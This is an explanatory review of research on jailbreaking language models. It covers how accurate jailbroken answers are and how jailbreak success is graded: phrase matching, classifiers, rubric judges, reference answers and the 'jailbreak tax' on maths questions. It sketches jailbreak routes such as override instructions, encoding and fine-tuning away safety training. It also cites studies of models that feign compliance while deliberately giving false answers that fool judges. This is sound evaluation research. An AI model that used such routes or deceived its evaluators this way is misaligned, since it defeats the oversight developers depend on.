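# How accurate is information obtained by bypassing AI safeguards, and what its errors mean for misuse risk

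## Jailbreaks and the ways an answer can fail

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn patterns from an enormous body of text and use them to reply to what people type. The training that enables a model to explain vaccines or repair a web page also leaves it with material that could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or run a fraud. Developers try to stop their models from giving that kind of help, and other people try to get it anyway. Much research has measured how often those people succeed, but much less has examined how good the answers they get are. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described that second question as still largely unexplored.

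Developers use safeguards, namely refusal training, filters and monitoring, to stop a model from giving dangerous help. In refusal training, people rate the model's replies or supply examples of good ones, and the developer adjusts the model until it declines dangerous requests. Filters are separate programs that scan requests and replies and can block either. Monitoring means watching how people use the service so that the company can cut off those who misuse it. All of these can fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), filters are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

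All of these measures block access to knowledge the model still has. Developers can also try to keep that knowledge out of the model, by removing risky documents from its training text or by training it afterwards to lose a particular ability ("unlearning"). Bengio and colleagues report that removing documents seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that unlearning has been hard to make robust. Someone who gets past a block may get an accurate answer, but a model that never learned the subject can only guess, even if it doesn't refuse.

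A jailbreak is any input or change to a model that gets it to answer what its safeguards should block. Some researchers use the word only for prompts, including Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a standard test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Nikolić and colleagues also count retraining a model as a jailbreak. The broader definition is more convenient here because the answers can be wrong whether the jailbreak is a prompt or retraining.

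Jailbreaks work often enough for the quality of the answers to matter, though measured success rates vary widely. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. Maple and colleagues sent single messages, built from known techniques, to eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, although three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. The two results hardly conflict, because one test gave skilled people ten tries and the other used a fixed set of single messages. Neither figure measures how many of the replies would have been useful to anyone.

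### Three routes to an unrestricted answer

The first route is prompting, which changes only the wording of the request and leaves the model itself unchanged. Examples include role-play, encoding or translating the text, and adding instructions meant to override the developer's. The model retains all its knowledge, but it now has to process the jailbreak as well as answer the question. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that these two tasks may compete for the same capacity, causing small reasoning errors to accumulate. They did not test this possible mechanism directly.

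A person can also alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its replies. This is easiest with an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that users can train such a model further until its safety training no longer has any effect, and that companies face a similar problem when they let customers retrain a model whose weights stay private. Someone who alters the weights does not need to disguise a request, but risks damaging the model. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares three kinds of alteration in two small open-weight models. All three made the models comply with harmful requests nearly every time. One also made the models lose a broad range of their abilities. Another left those abilities largely intact, but the resulting models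 claimed to have completed actions they had no means of taking and invented facts about things that do not exist.

Finally, some models have no refusals or filters to bypass, either because they never had them or because somebody removed them and passed the model on. Researchers also need these unsafeguarded models as a baseline for what a model can do. Zhu and colleagues used a "helpful-only" variant of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in one experiment. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, used an "uncensored" model to check facts in jailbroken answers, because ordinary models often avoid dangerous material even when the task is only to check it. An unsafeguarded model's accuracy is limited only by its own ability. For open-weight models, that limit is not far below the best available, since the *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind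 the leading closed models in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues add that a developer cannot recall published weights and by default cannot see what people do with them.

### Four ways for an answer to fail

Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to give baking advice. Someone jailbreaks the model and asks for a white bread recipe.

An answer may contain nothing false and still be too empty to use. For example, a model asked how to bake bread might write three paragraphs about the history of bread and then advise the reader only to combine good ingredients with care.

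An answer may also be incomplete. A bread recipe might give the right quantities and describe the kneading well, but leave out the time the dough needs to rise. An experienced baker would fill the gap without noticing it, while a beginner would end up with a dense loaf. Whether an omission ruins an answer therefore depends partly on the reader, whereas an empty answer is useless to everyone.

The answer may be mistaken. A recipe might cover every stage in order but tell the reader to stir the yeast into boiling water, which kills it. This is a critical error, meaning a mistake that would by itself make the procedure fail, and it can appear on a page that is otherwise correct. Mistakes also include fabrication, which is false content that a model produces without any sign of intent, such as a citation to a cookbook that does not exist. Most of the literature calls this hallucination, but the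 term is sometimes used loosely. Mei and colleagues, for instance, also apply it to replies that argue against the request, go off topic or turn into gibberish, which are closer to empty answers than to false ones.

Lastly, the answer may be deliberately false. The text is again the same, word for word, and tells the reader to use boiling water, but this time the model has the correct method and has deliberately made it wrong instead of refusing. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) documents this deliberately false compliance in several leading models.

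A reader with only the two boiling-water recipes could not tell which was the honest mistake, but the difference affects whether another attempt could work. Rewording the question will probably not help if the model doesn't know how to use yeast, but if it does know, a different approach might produce the correct recipe.

Researchers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which a judge counts the jailbreak as having worked. The judge, which can be a person, a program, or another model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The crudest judges only search the reply for stock phrases of refusal. Such a judge would count all four recipes as successes because none contains a refusal phrase, even though none of them would produce bread. It would give a working recipe the same score. The lack of a refusal is therefore evidence about the model's safeguards,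 but it doesn't show whether the answer failed or in which of the four ways.

Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, observed that papers proposing new jailbreaks often report success rates near 100%, and found that the usual scoring methods substantially overstate how well jailbreaks work compared with human judgments of the same answers. Nikolić and colleagues tested accuracy by making models refuse ordinary mathematics questions, bypassing the refusals with a range of jailbreaks, and checking the answers. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals, but the loss of accuracy ranged from little or nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak.

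### Three comparisons

Researchers judge whether an answer is "bad" by comparing it with one of three different things. These comparisons are easy to confuse because all of them can start from the same set of answers.

Jailbroken answers can be compared with three baselines. The first is the truth, and the error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. The second is the same model without its safeguards, and the jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy lost when it answers under a jailbreak. The third is what people could already do without the model, and marginal risk is the risk the model adds beyond that. Kapoor and colleagues, writing about open-weight models, use closed models and existing technology such as web search as this third baseline.

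Invented numbers show how much these can differ. On 100 harmless questions with known answers, the unsafeguarded model gets 50 right. The same model under a jailbreak answers all 100 and gets 45 right. A person with a search engine and an afternoon, but no model, also gets 45 right.

| Compared with | Result | Verdict on the jailbroken answers |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 55 of 100 wrong | Unreliable: an error rate of 55% |
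| The unsafeguarded model | 45 right instead of 50 | Nearly undamaged: a jailbreak tax of 10% |
| A person with a search engine | 45 right against 45 | No gain in accuracy |

So the model is wrong more often than not, the jailbreak has barely reduced its accuracy, and the person using it is no better off. If that person could have found only 15 of the answers alone, the error rate and the jailbreak tax would be the same, but the jailbroken model would triple the number of questions they could get right, to 45.

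Two cautions apply to the bottom row. First, equal scores do not prove that the model is useless to the person. The model and the search engine may fail on different questions, so someone who uses both could score higher than with either alone, and the model might also save time. Second, accuracy is only one part of risk, which Maple and colleagues define as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. Two more correct answers on a dangerous subject might add much more risk than 30 more on a subject where nobody can do much damage.

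The jailbreak tax is a fraction of the model's original ability, so a strong model can lose part of its ability and still outperform a weaker model at full strength. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, under jailbreaks and with its longest reasoning setting, still scored higher on average on each of their five tests than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

### What the dispute is about

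Do these errors hold misuse back, do they matter little, or do they create harms of their own? Each view has evidence behind it.

Mei and colleagues argue that many recorded jailbreaks pose no real threat because their output is wrong or unusable, and that counting them as breaches draws research away from real dangers. Souly and colleagues similarly find that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. On this view, the poor quality of the answers is an unintended safeguard against misuse.

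Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, the structured arguments with which a developer tries to show that a system's risk is acceptably low, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model meaningfully worse. Across 28 jailbreaks, the average loss fell from 33.1% of normal performance for the weakest Claude model they tested to 7.7% for the strongest. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the models, although the finding that jailbroken models stay capable is not obviously flattering to the company. A more serious limitation is that all five tests were multiple choice, and picking the right option from a list is much easier than writing a plan in which every step has to be correct. In a preliminary experiment on a task where the model had to act on its own, the average loss was 40%.

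Errors can do harm of their own, because a wrong instruction can still be dangerous. A botched plumbing repair, for example, can flood both the kitchen and the neighbours' kitchen. Errors can also corrupt the evidence that developers work from. *Strategic Dishonesty* reports that deliberately false answers fooled every output-based judge it tested, so a model that had revealed nothing useful appeared to have been jailbroken. But the paper also notes that such answers can act as a decoy and waste an attacker's time, which supports the view that errors limit misuse.

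Much of the disagreement comes from considering different models, tasks and users. Mei and colleagues wrote in 2024, while Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2026 about much stronger systems. A critical error may ruin the whole project for a user who can't recognise it, but only delays a user who can.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the accuracy of jailbroken answers and the risk they pose, and each has different limits. Graded answers can be used to estimate how often a jailbreak yields something that looks harmful and usable, but the estimate depends on how well the judge knows the subject. Harmless stand-in questions with known answers allow exact measurement of the error rate and the jailbreak tax (the accuracy lost to the jailbreak), but for arithmetic and textbook biology rather than a real plot. Studies of why models produce falsehoods can help distinguish errors due to ignorance from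 deliberate ones. Tests within a single field can reveal whether errors in computer code, for example, are easier to spot and fix than errors in chemistry. Trials in which people use the answers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other sources alone. These trials come closest to measuring marginal risk, though the volunteers may not resemble the people likely to cause harm. Records of actual misuse do cover such people, but only the ones who were caught. Risk models can combine all this evidence into an estimate of expected harm, but the estimate depends on every guess in the model, including how many people will try.

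## How the answers are graded

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of an attack success rate as the share of requests for which a judge accepts at least one answer. The researcher may collect several answers to each request.

The choice of requests can distort the success rate before grading begins. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly and colleagues note that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular list from 2023, are for bomb-making instructions. Other lists include questions that models answer without a jailbreak, or that nobody could answer, such as whether the user has cancer given "these symptoms", with no symptoms listed. The number of tries also affects the rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each try has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 tries will succeed about 60%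 of the time, even though the jailbreak is no more effective on each try.

The judge's effect is easier to isolate, because researchers can grade the same answers with different judges. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and graded the answers in three ways. The average success rate was 68.3% with phrase matching, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with a model that followed a written rubric. They had no independent human labels for these answers, so they could not determine which method was most accurate.

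### Matching refusal phrases

Phrase matching appealed to the first researchers who had thousands of answers to grade, because searching for stock refusals costs almost nothing and always gives the same result on the same text.

Souly and colleagues tested phrase matching against human ratings. They collected answers from four models to 60 forbidden requests under 17 jailbreaks. Five labellers from a commercial labelling company rated how fully each answer was jailbroken, and the researchers treated the median rating as the correct score for 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching gave scores that were 0.484 too high on average. It also ranked jailbreaks poorly. For one of the models, the correlation between its ranking and the human ranking was −0.394, so the jailbreaks it ranked high tended to be ones that people rated low.

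Translation jailbreaks put the request into a language the model has seen little of. In 150 such cases, Nguyen and colleagues found that phrase matching counted 144 successes, while the rubric-based judge counted 4. They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 were only the request translated back into English. Those replies gave no help, but they also contained no apology for phrase matching to detect.

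Phrase matching passes all four of the failed bread recipes. It can also make the opposite error and count a good recipe that opens with an apology as a refusal.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of relying on a list of phrases. The best known comes from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues. They trained a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to read a description of a forbidden behaviour and an answer, then output yes or no for whether the answer exhibits that behaviour.

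Other researchers reuse moderation classifiers, which estimate whether a text is toxic or unsafe. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that these are poorly suited to the job because toxic text may not answer the request, and a harmful answer may use neutral language. In Souly and colleagues' comparison, scores from OpenAI's moderation tool were 0.161 too low, while HarmBench's classifier was almost unbiased, with scores 0.013 too high.

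A grader's average error can be near zero even when it makes mistakes, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). The answers came from HarmBench's own validation set, so the classifier might do worse on answers from elsewhere.

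Llama Guard, another widely used classifier, also tends to over-count. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that it marked many harmless answers as unsafe. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a version of Llama Guard agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors were on answers that both raters thought safe. But the strictest of the four judges in the same check erred the other way, rejecting ten answers that the raters had counted as compliant.

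Classifiers of this kind can detect gibberish and changes of subject, at least when the training examples included them, but they can't be relied on to catch factual errors. HarmBench's classifier checks whether an answer is an instance of the forbidden behaviour, and an answer can qualify despite its errors, just as a bread recipe that wrongly calls for boiling water is still a bread recipe.

### A general model as judge

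Many researchers now ask a general-purpose model whether the jailbreak worked instead of training a model to judge this. This is convenient, but the verdict depends heavily on the model and the question.

Gao tried three small open-weight models as judges on the same 596 answers. The answers they called harmful usually were, with precision between 0.81 and 0.94. But they caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers, so the same jailbreak could look weak or strong depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the question, and larger models would probably do better. Still, misses are also a problem in more professional evaluations. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judge against a human-labelled sample of 400 answers from two leading models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that it missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in computer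 security. False alarms were less common, at 7.6% for chemical threats and under 3% in the other fields.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different fault by adding a control that most jailbreak studies leave out. The study gave four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, and 100 harmless requests on matching themes. A model judge then labelled each answer as a jailbreak or not. When a harmless request is in plain language, there is no attack, so any jailbreak label is an error. The judge labelled between 61% and 70% of these answers as jailbreaks, depending on which model had answered.

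On the harmful requests, the attack success rate according to the judge was within one percentage point of the share of requests the models had not refused. So an expensive judge had done little more than a phrase matcher does. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of their attack success rates was fit to report, including those they had measured earlier, and published only refusal rates. The finding concerns one judge with one set of instructions, and it doesn't imply that 61 to 70% of reported jailbreaks are false. It is worrying because the usual validation would hardly reveal the problem. If researchers check a judge only on answers to harmful requests, a judge that detects compliance and a judge that detects harm will agree most of the time.

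When a reply only repeated the disguised request, Zhang and colleagues' refusal judge, following its instructions, classed it as a refusal in all 1,500 test cases. A phrase matcher would count the same reply as a success.

### Rubrics, and why convincing is not correct

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to grade how much an answer would help the person who asked. A judge model, GPT-4o mini in their tests, reads the forbidden request and the answer. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

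score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal makes the first bracket zero, so the whole score is zero. Otherwise the score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A judge might rate the answer that gave a history of bread instead of a recipe 1 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, which become 0 and 0.5, for a score of 0.25. The recipe that leaves out the rising time might get 4 and 5, for a score of 0.875. The recipe with boiling water gives exact quantities in the right order and reads like any other recipe, so it gets 5 and 5, for a score of 1, unless the judge knows that boiling water kills yeast.

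The rubric is good for detecting empty answers and fairly good for incomplete ones, but it can't detect errors that the judge doesn't recognise. The judge is instructed to write down any errors or flaws before scoring, and it can lower its rating for convincingness if it finds one. But the formula has no term for correctness, and the judge is instructed to give the higher score when unsure. Convincingness is a weak clue to accuracy because language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts right. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can seem specific and convincing and still be wrong or unworkable. For the same reason, an answer can also score well when a model pretends to comply but deliberately gives false information.

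Accuracy matters more for some requests than others. A threatening letter or a fake news story doesn't need to be accurate to do harm, and two of StrongREJECT's six categories are hate and disinformation. The usefulness of instructions, however, depends mostly on whether they are correct.

The rubric did well on the 1,361 labelled answers, with an average bias of 0.012 and an average error of 0.077. Much of that accuracy came from recognising worthless answers. Among answers that people rated above zero, the average error was 0.196, about a fifth of the scale. Souly and colleagues had also chosen requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it means that the rubric was tested on questions where a judge model is likely to know the facts.

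### Splitting the request into parts

A confident opening or a long digression can sway a judge that gives only a single overall verdict. JADES (Chu et al., 2025) is designed to prevent this by breaking the request into smaller, weighted questions. The judge finds the sentences in the answer that bear on each question, scores them on a five-level scale, and adds up the weighted scores. JailMeter (Huang et al., 2026) extracts the parts of the answer relevant to the request, then judges whether they capture the request's intent and are complete enough.

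Mu compared both with four older judges, including HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, on two sets of answers that people had labelled. One, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. The other, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. None are outright refusals, but people labelled only 73 as successful. Five of the six judges run on a general model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from the method.

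JADES came first on both sets, with 92.3% and 95.2% agreement with the human labels. StrongREJECT followed with 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier was third on both, with 88.3% on JailbreakQR. Agreement alone can be misleading on the second set, where a judge that rejected every answer would agree with the human labels 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, reached 85.5% agreement there, but its precision was 64.7%. By Mu's figures, about 30 of the 85 answers it accepted were failures, compared with about 10 of the 77 that JADES accepted.

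Mu acknowledges that JailbreakQR comes from the paper that introduced JADES, and JailMeter-Eva from the paper that introduced JailMeter. Each judge may have an advantage on its own dataset, but that can't fully explain the results, because JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, where JailMeter didn't reach the top three. Mu suggests that structured judging brings verdicts closer to those of people. The results only partly support this, since JailMeter also works in steps, and another judge that lagged behind applies three separate criteria.

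Splitting the request exposes omissions, because a missing part scores zero, but it handles critical errors less well. Suppose a judge divides the bread recipe into five equally weighted questions, on ingredients, yeast, kneading, rising and baking, then detects the boiling water and gives zero for the yeast but full marks for the rest. The recipe scores 0.8. JADES sets the threshold for a fully successful answer at 0.75, so the recipe passes even though the dough won't rise. A weighted sum lets strong parts offset a failed one, even when that failure makes the whole answer useless. A judge could give the yeast more weight, but only by identifying beforehand which step would ruin the loaf.

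### Comparison with reference answers

None of these methods compares an answer with a known correct one. BabyBLUE, which Mei and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to do that. It puts each answer through six checks, called "evaluators", in three stages.

The classification stage uses only the general evaluator, which starts with HarmBench's classifier. If the classifier returns yes, a model without safeguards reasons through the answer and can overturn that verdict. In the textual stage, a coherence evaluator checks for rambling and repetition, and a context evaluator measures how many of the people and things named in the request reappear in the answer. In the functionality stage, the choice of evaluator depends on the subject. An instruction evaluator tests whether computer code works by running it in a sealed-off environment. A knowledge evaluator compares scientific and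 technical answers with references from human experts. A toxicity evaluator checks whether text that is supposed to be abusive is, because models sometimes appear to go along with such a request and then argue against it.

Unlike a rubric, BabyBLUE has instruction and knowledge evaluators, which can catch an answer that is complete and fluent but wrong. If a request has no reference answer, however, the knowledge evaluator relies on its own model's knowledge and misses any error it shares with the model that wrote the answer. After the classification stage, answers to open-ended requests that fit no subject category get only the coherence check.

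Mei and colleagues used BabyBLUE to test 28 models and 16 attack methods, and added 100 requests, 65 new and 35 adapted from HarmBench. On these requests, the success rate of seven jailbreaks against Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model, averaged 75% by AdvBench's phrase matching, 54% by HarmBench's classifier and 25% by BabyBLUE.

To check whether the lower rate was more accurate, the researchers had two groups of human experts review 200 randomly chosen answers, half to HarmBench's requests and half to the researchers' own. The experts considered 90 harmful.

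| Grading method | Answers it called harmful | Harmful according to the experts | Precision | Harmful answers it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (phrase matching) | 95 | 40 | 0.42 | 50 of 90 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 110 | 70 | 0.64 | 20 of 90 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 68 | 0.86 | 22 of 90 |

Of the 110 answers that HarmBench's classifier called harmful, 40 were not. Phrase matching did slightly worse than chance. It flagged 95 of the 200 answers as harmful and was right about 40, while 95 answers picked at random would include about 43 harmful ones. The overall success rate it gave, 47.5%, was still close to the experts' 45%, because the 55 harmless answers it flagged nearly offset the 50 harmful ones it missed. BabyBLUE's rate was further off, at 39.5%, because the harmful answers it missed outnumbered the harmless ones it flagged by two to one.

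These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and half the sample came from a set that Mei and colleagues had built around their own evaluators. HarmBench's classifier has done better in later checks. Besides Gao's and Mu's results, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared several judges in a small study and found that HarmBench's agreed best with human labels, both with and without defences. Part of the difference may come from what people were checking for. Labellers who ask whether an answer complies will agree with a classifier that accepts a fluent mistake, but an expert with a reference answer won't.

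### Expert review

Every grading method so far is itself scored against human judgments, which are slow to collect. Souly and colleagues spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on those 1,361 answers, or about $1.84 each. Their automated judge could grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, several thousand times cheaper per answer. Their labellers weren't hired as specialists. Mei and colleagues relied on volunteers for the chemical and biological reference answers, which may help explain why their added set stopped at 100 requests.

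Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two human raters gave the same verdict on 76% of 288 answers, less often than either agreed with the model judge (82.3% and 81.2%). Random choices between two verdicts would match half the time. The paper presents the result as support for its judge, and the judge did disagree with each rater less often than the raters disagreed with each other. But because the raters disagreed on about one answer in four, agreement with them can't establish that the judge is right. The three annotators of JailbreakQR agreed more closely, scoring 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The *AI Security Leaderboard* handled disagreements between judge and human by having people relabel all the disputed answers without seeing the earlier verdicts.

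Those figures are for annotators, and specialists would presumably agree more about facts. But they would still have to decide how useful an answer must be to count as help, and whether to grade the recipe that omits the rising time by its use to an experienced baker or to a beginner.

Even when experts fully agree on a grade, they have usually only read the answer, because hardly anyone carries out the procedure. BabyBLUE could run code in a sealed environment, but nobody can responsibly test a biological or chemical answer that way. Experts will catch a step that contradicts what they know, but they are less likely to catch one that looks right on paper and fails in practice. They may also reject an unusual step that would have worked. The size and direction of the error in expert review are therefore unknown.

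### How false positives inflate a success rate

A judge's mistakes affect the reported rate in a way that is easy to calculate. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula, which in words is:

reported rate = (recall × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts. Gao's figures for HarmBench's classifier give a recall of 97.4% and imply a false-positive rate of about 16%. The table also includes a judge that misses more successes but accepts fewer failures. It misses 23.6% of real successes, as the *AI Security Leaderboard*'s judge does, and for simplicity its false-positive rate is set at 3% in every field.

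| True success rate | Reported by a judge that over-counts | Reported by a judge that misses successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 3% |
| 5% | 20% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% | 18% |
| 50% | 57% | 40% |
| 80% | 81% | 62% |

False positives distort the results most when jailbreaks seldom work, because there are more failures to mistake for successes. When the true success rate is 5%, the over-counting judge reports four times as many successes as there are, and about three quarters of those it reports are false. When the true rate is 80%, its estimate is almost exactly right. The other judge overstates low rates slightly and understates high ones badly. Understating high rates is the more dangerous mistake for a developer.

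Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. That is better than nothing, but precision depends on how common real successes are. Gao measured it on answers of which 45% were harmful. Applied to the row where the true rate is 5%, the correction turns 20% into 17%, still more than three times too high. Solving the formula for the true rate works better:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

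This recovers the 5% if the judge makes errors as often on the new answers as it did on the ones used to test it. The large differences between checks of the same HarmBench classifier suggest that researchers shouldn't assume a judge's error rate will stay the same.

Repeated tries make grading less accurate, since each one gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures, with independent errors. If a model answers every request 50 times and never gives real help, the judge will still report a success rate of 39.5%. They also tested Llama 2 by putting 50 unaltered requests to it a hundred times each, with no jailbreak. The success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. When they read the answers themselves, they put the rate at roughly 42%, which they call an informal estimate.

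## Tests with questions whose answers are known

All the grading methods so far depend on a person or a program recognising a wrong answer. An answer key removes that dependence. If the answer to a word problem is 42, a simple program can mark any other answer wrong, however convincing the working looks. But models don't refuse word problems, so there is no safeguard for a jailbreak to bypass.

Nikolić and colleagues first measured how well a model normally did on a set of harmless questions. They then instructed or trained it to refuse all questions on the same subject, and applied the jailbreaks.

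The design also provides a baseline, because researchers who add the refusal themselves still have the original model for comparison. Outsiders who jailbreak a commercial model rarely have a version without safeguards.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues calculate three quantities. In words, they are:

success rate = questions answered / questions asked

accuracy given success = correct answers / questions answered

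jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy in the last formula is measured only on questions where the jailbreak succeeded, so questions that the model still refuses don't lower it. The tax is negative if a model does better under a jailbreak.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of the problems right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. If a jailbreak got it to answer 500 of 1,000 problems it had been told to refuse, and 300 of those answers were right (the 500 and 300 are invented), the success rate would be 50%, the accuracy given success would be 60%, and the tax would be (93.9 − 60) / 93.9, or 36%.

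The loss could also be calculated over all 1,000 problems. The model got 30% of them right, which gives a loss of 68%. That figure combines refusals with wrong answers, which affect the person asking differently. They can recognize a refusal and try again, but they may not notice that an answer is wrong.

But leaving out the refused questions can make the jailbreak tax look too small. If a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions, the model's accuracy on those questions is compared with a baseline that covers both easy and hard ones. The problem is worst for jailbreaks that seldom work, and in one of Nikolić and colleagues' tests a jailbreak succeeded less than 20% of the time.

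The type of question also limits how large the tax can get. A model that picks at random among four options is right about a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 70B normally scores 79.2% on the study's four-option biology questions, so a jailbreak that reduced it to guessing would produce a tax of about 68%. On GSM8K the model has to supply a number, so guesses are almost never right and the tax can approach 100%.

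### An earlier test on general knowledge

Souly and colleagues had already tried a simpler version in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They picked 171 questions at random from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, rewrote them with 37 jailbreaks, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They didn't make the model refuse anything, and it would have answered the questions without a jailbreak, so any drop in its score had to come from the jailbreak's effect on its ability.

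They then compared those scores with how often each jailbreak got three models to answer forbidden requests. The jailbreaks that drew the most answers tended to lower GPT-4o's score the most. A parallel experiment gave the forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had used further training to undo its safety training. Dolphin answers such requests without a jailbreak, so differences between jailbreaks should again reflect ability. The pattern was the same, but this experiment had no answer key and relied on the StrongREJECT judge.

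With 171 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the test could easily miss a small drop in accuracy from any one jailbreak. The pattern across all 37 jailbreaks is more reliable, but part of it may come from how the researchers measured willingness. They used phrase matching, so a jailbreak that garbles the model's replies would score high on willingness and low on ability. A few such jailbreaks could create an apparent trade-off even if there were none among the jailbreaks that produce readable answers.

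### Making models refuse mathematics

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. The methods included adding instructions, supplying long runs of example dialogue, retraining the model, searching automatically for effective wording, and rewriting or translating the questions. The questions included 1,000 on biology from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test designed as a proxy for hazardous knowledge; 1,000 from GSM8K; and competition mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty.

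The researchers induced refusal in three ways. The simplest was a standing instruction to decline a subject, placed where the jailbreaks could not alter it. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems, but the smaller 8B version refused only 69.5%, so it would have answered nearly a third of them without any jailbreak. Training the models on examples of refusals produced refusal rates of about 95% for both sizes.

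Both of these refusals are artificial. To test a real one, the researchers had GPT-4o reword GSM8K problems to mention bombs, drugs or other alarming subjects while keeping the numbers and logic the same. They called the reworded problems EvilMath. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them because of its own safety training.

Rewording a problem can also make it harder or introduce errors. The researchers therefore made another reworded set, UnicornMath, with problems about unicorns, potions and gemstones. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the model had solved its UnicornMath version. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the study, got 95.1% on GSM8K but only 52.0% on UnicornMath, which contains nothing that a model would refuse. Without this control, the researchers could have attributed a loss of accuracy to jailbreaks when it came from the rewording.

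They also checked that making the models refuse had not damaged them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions before the researchers made it refuse mathematics, and 84.1% or 84.6% afterwards, depending on the method. They tested this more directly by cancelling the instruction to refuse with an opposite instruction, which fully restored the 70B model's accuracy. Since the model had kept its ability, any loss of accuracy under another jailbreak was caused by that jailbreak.

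On GSM8K, the worst jailbreak reduced the 70B model's accuracy by 91%, to about 8 correct answers in every 100. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy little or not at all on the same problems. Nikolić and colleagues report that the largest loss in the whole study was 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was up to 26% lower on EvilMath than on UnicornMath, even though some of the jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time.

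Wrong answers could look thorough. One UnicornMath problem asks how much more one of two carriers earns after 20 shipments, and the model correctly answered 20 kilograms of cargo. It refused the EvilMath version, in which the cargo was contraband. Under a jailbreak, it showed detailed working but divided the shipments wrongly between two rates of pay and got 7 kilograms.

The researchers found that a jailbreak's success rate didn't predict the size of the loss. Jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes. This seems to conflict with the trade-off that Souly and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different measures. Nikolić and colleagues asked for answers in a set format, which garbled replies would rarely match.

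Difficulty didn't predict the loss either. The 70B model's normal accuracy fell from 93.9% on GSM8K to 44.5% on the hardest competition problems, and one jailbreak removed more than 80% of that remaining accuracy. But the two jailbreaks with the highest taxes did the most damage on GSM8K's grade-school problems. Taxes were about as high for the 405B model as for the 70B and 8B models, and the researchers concluded that more capable models do not have a lower tax.

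### Five Claude models

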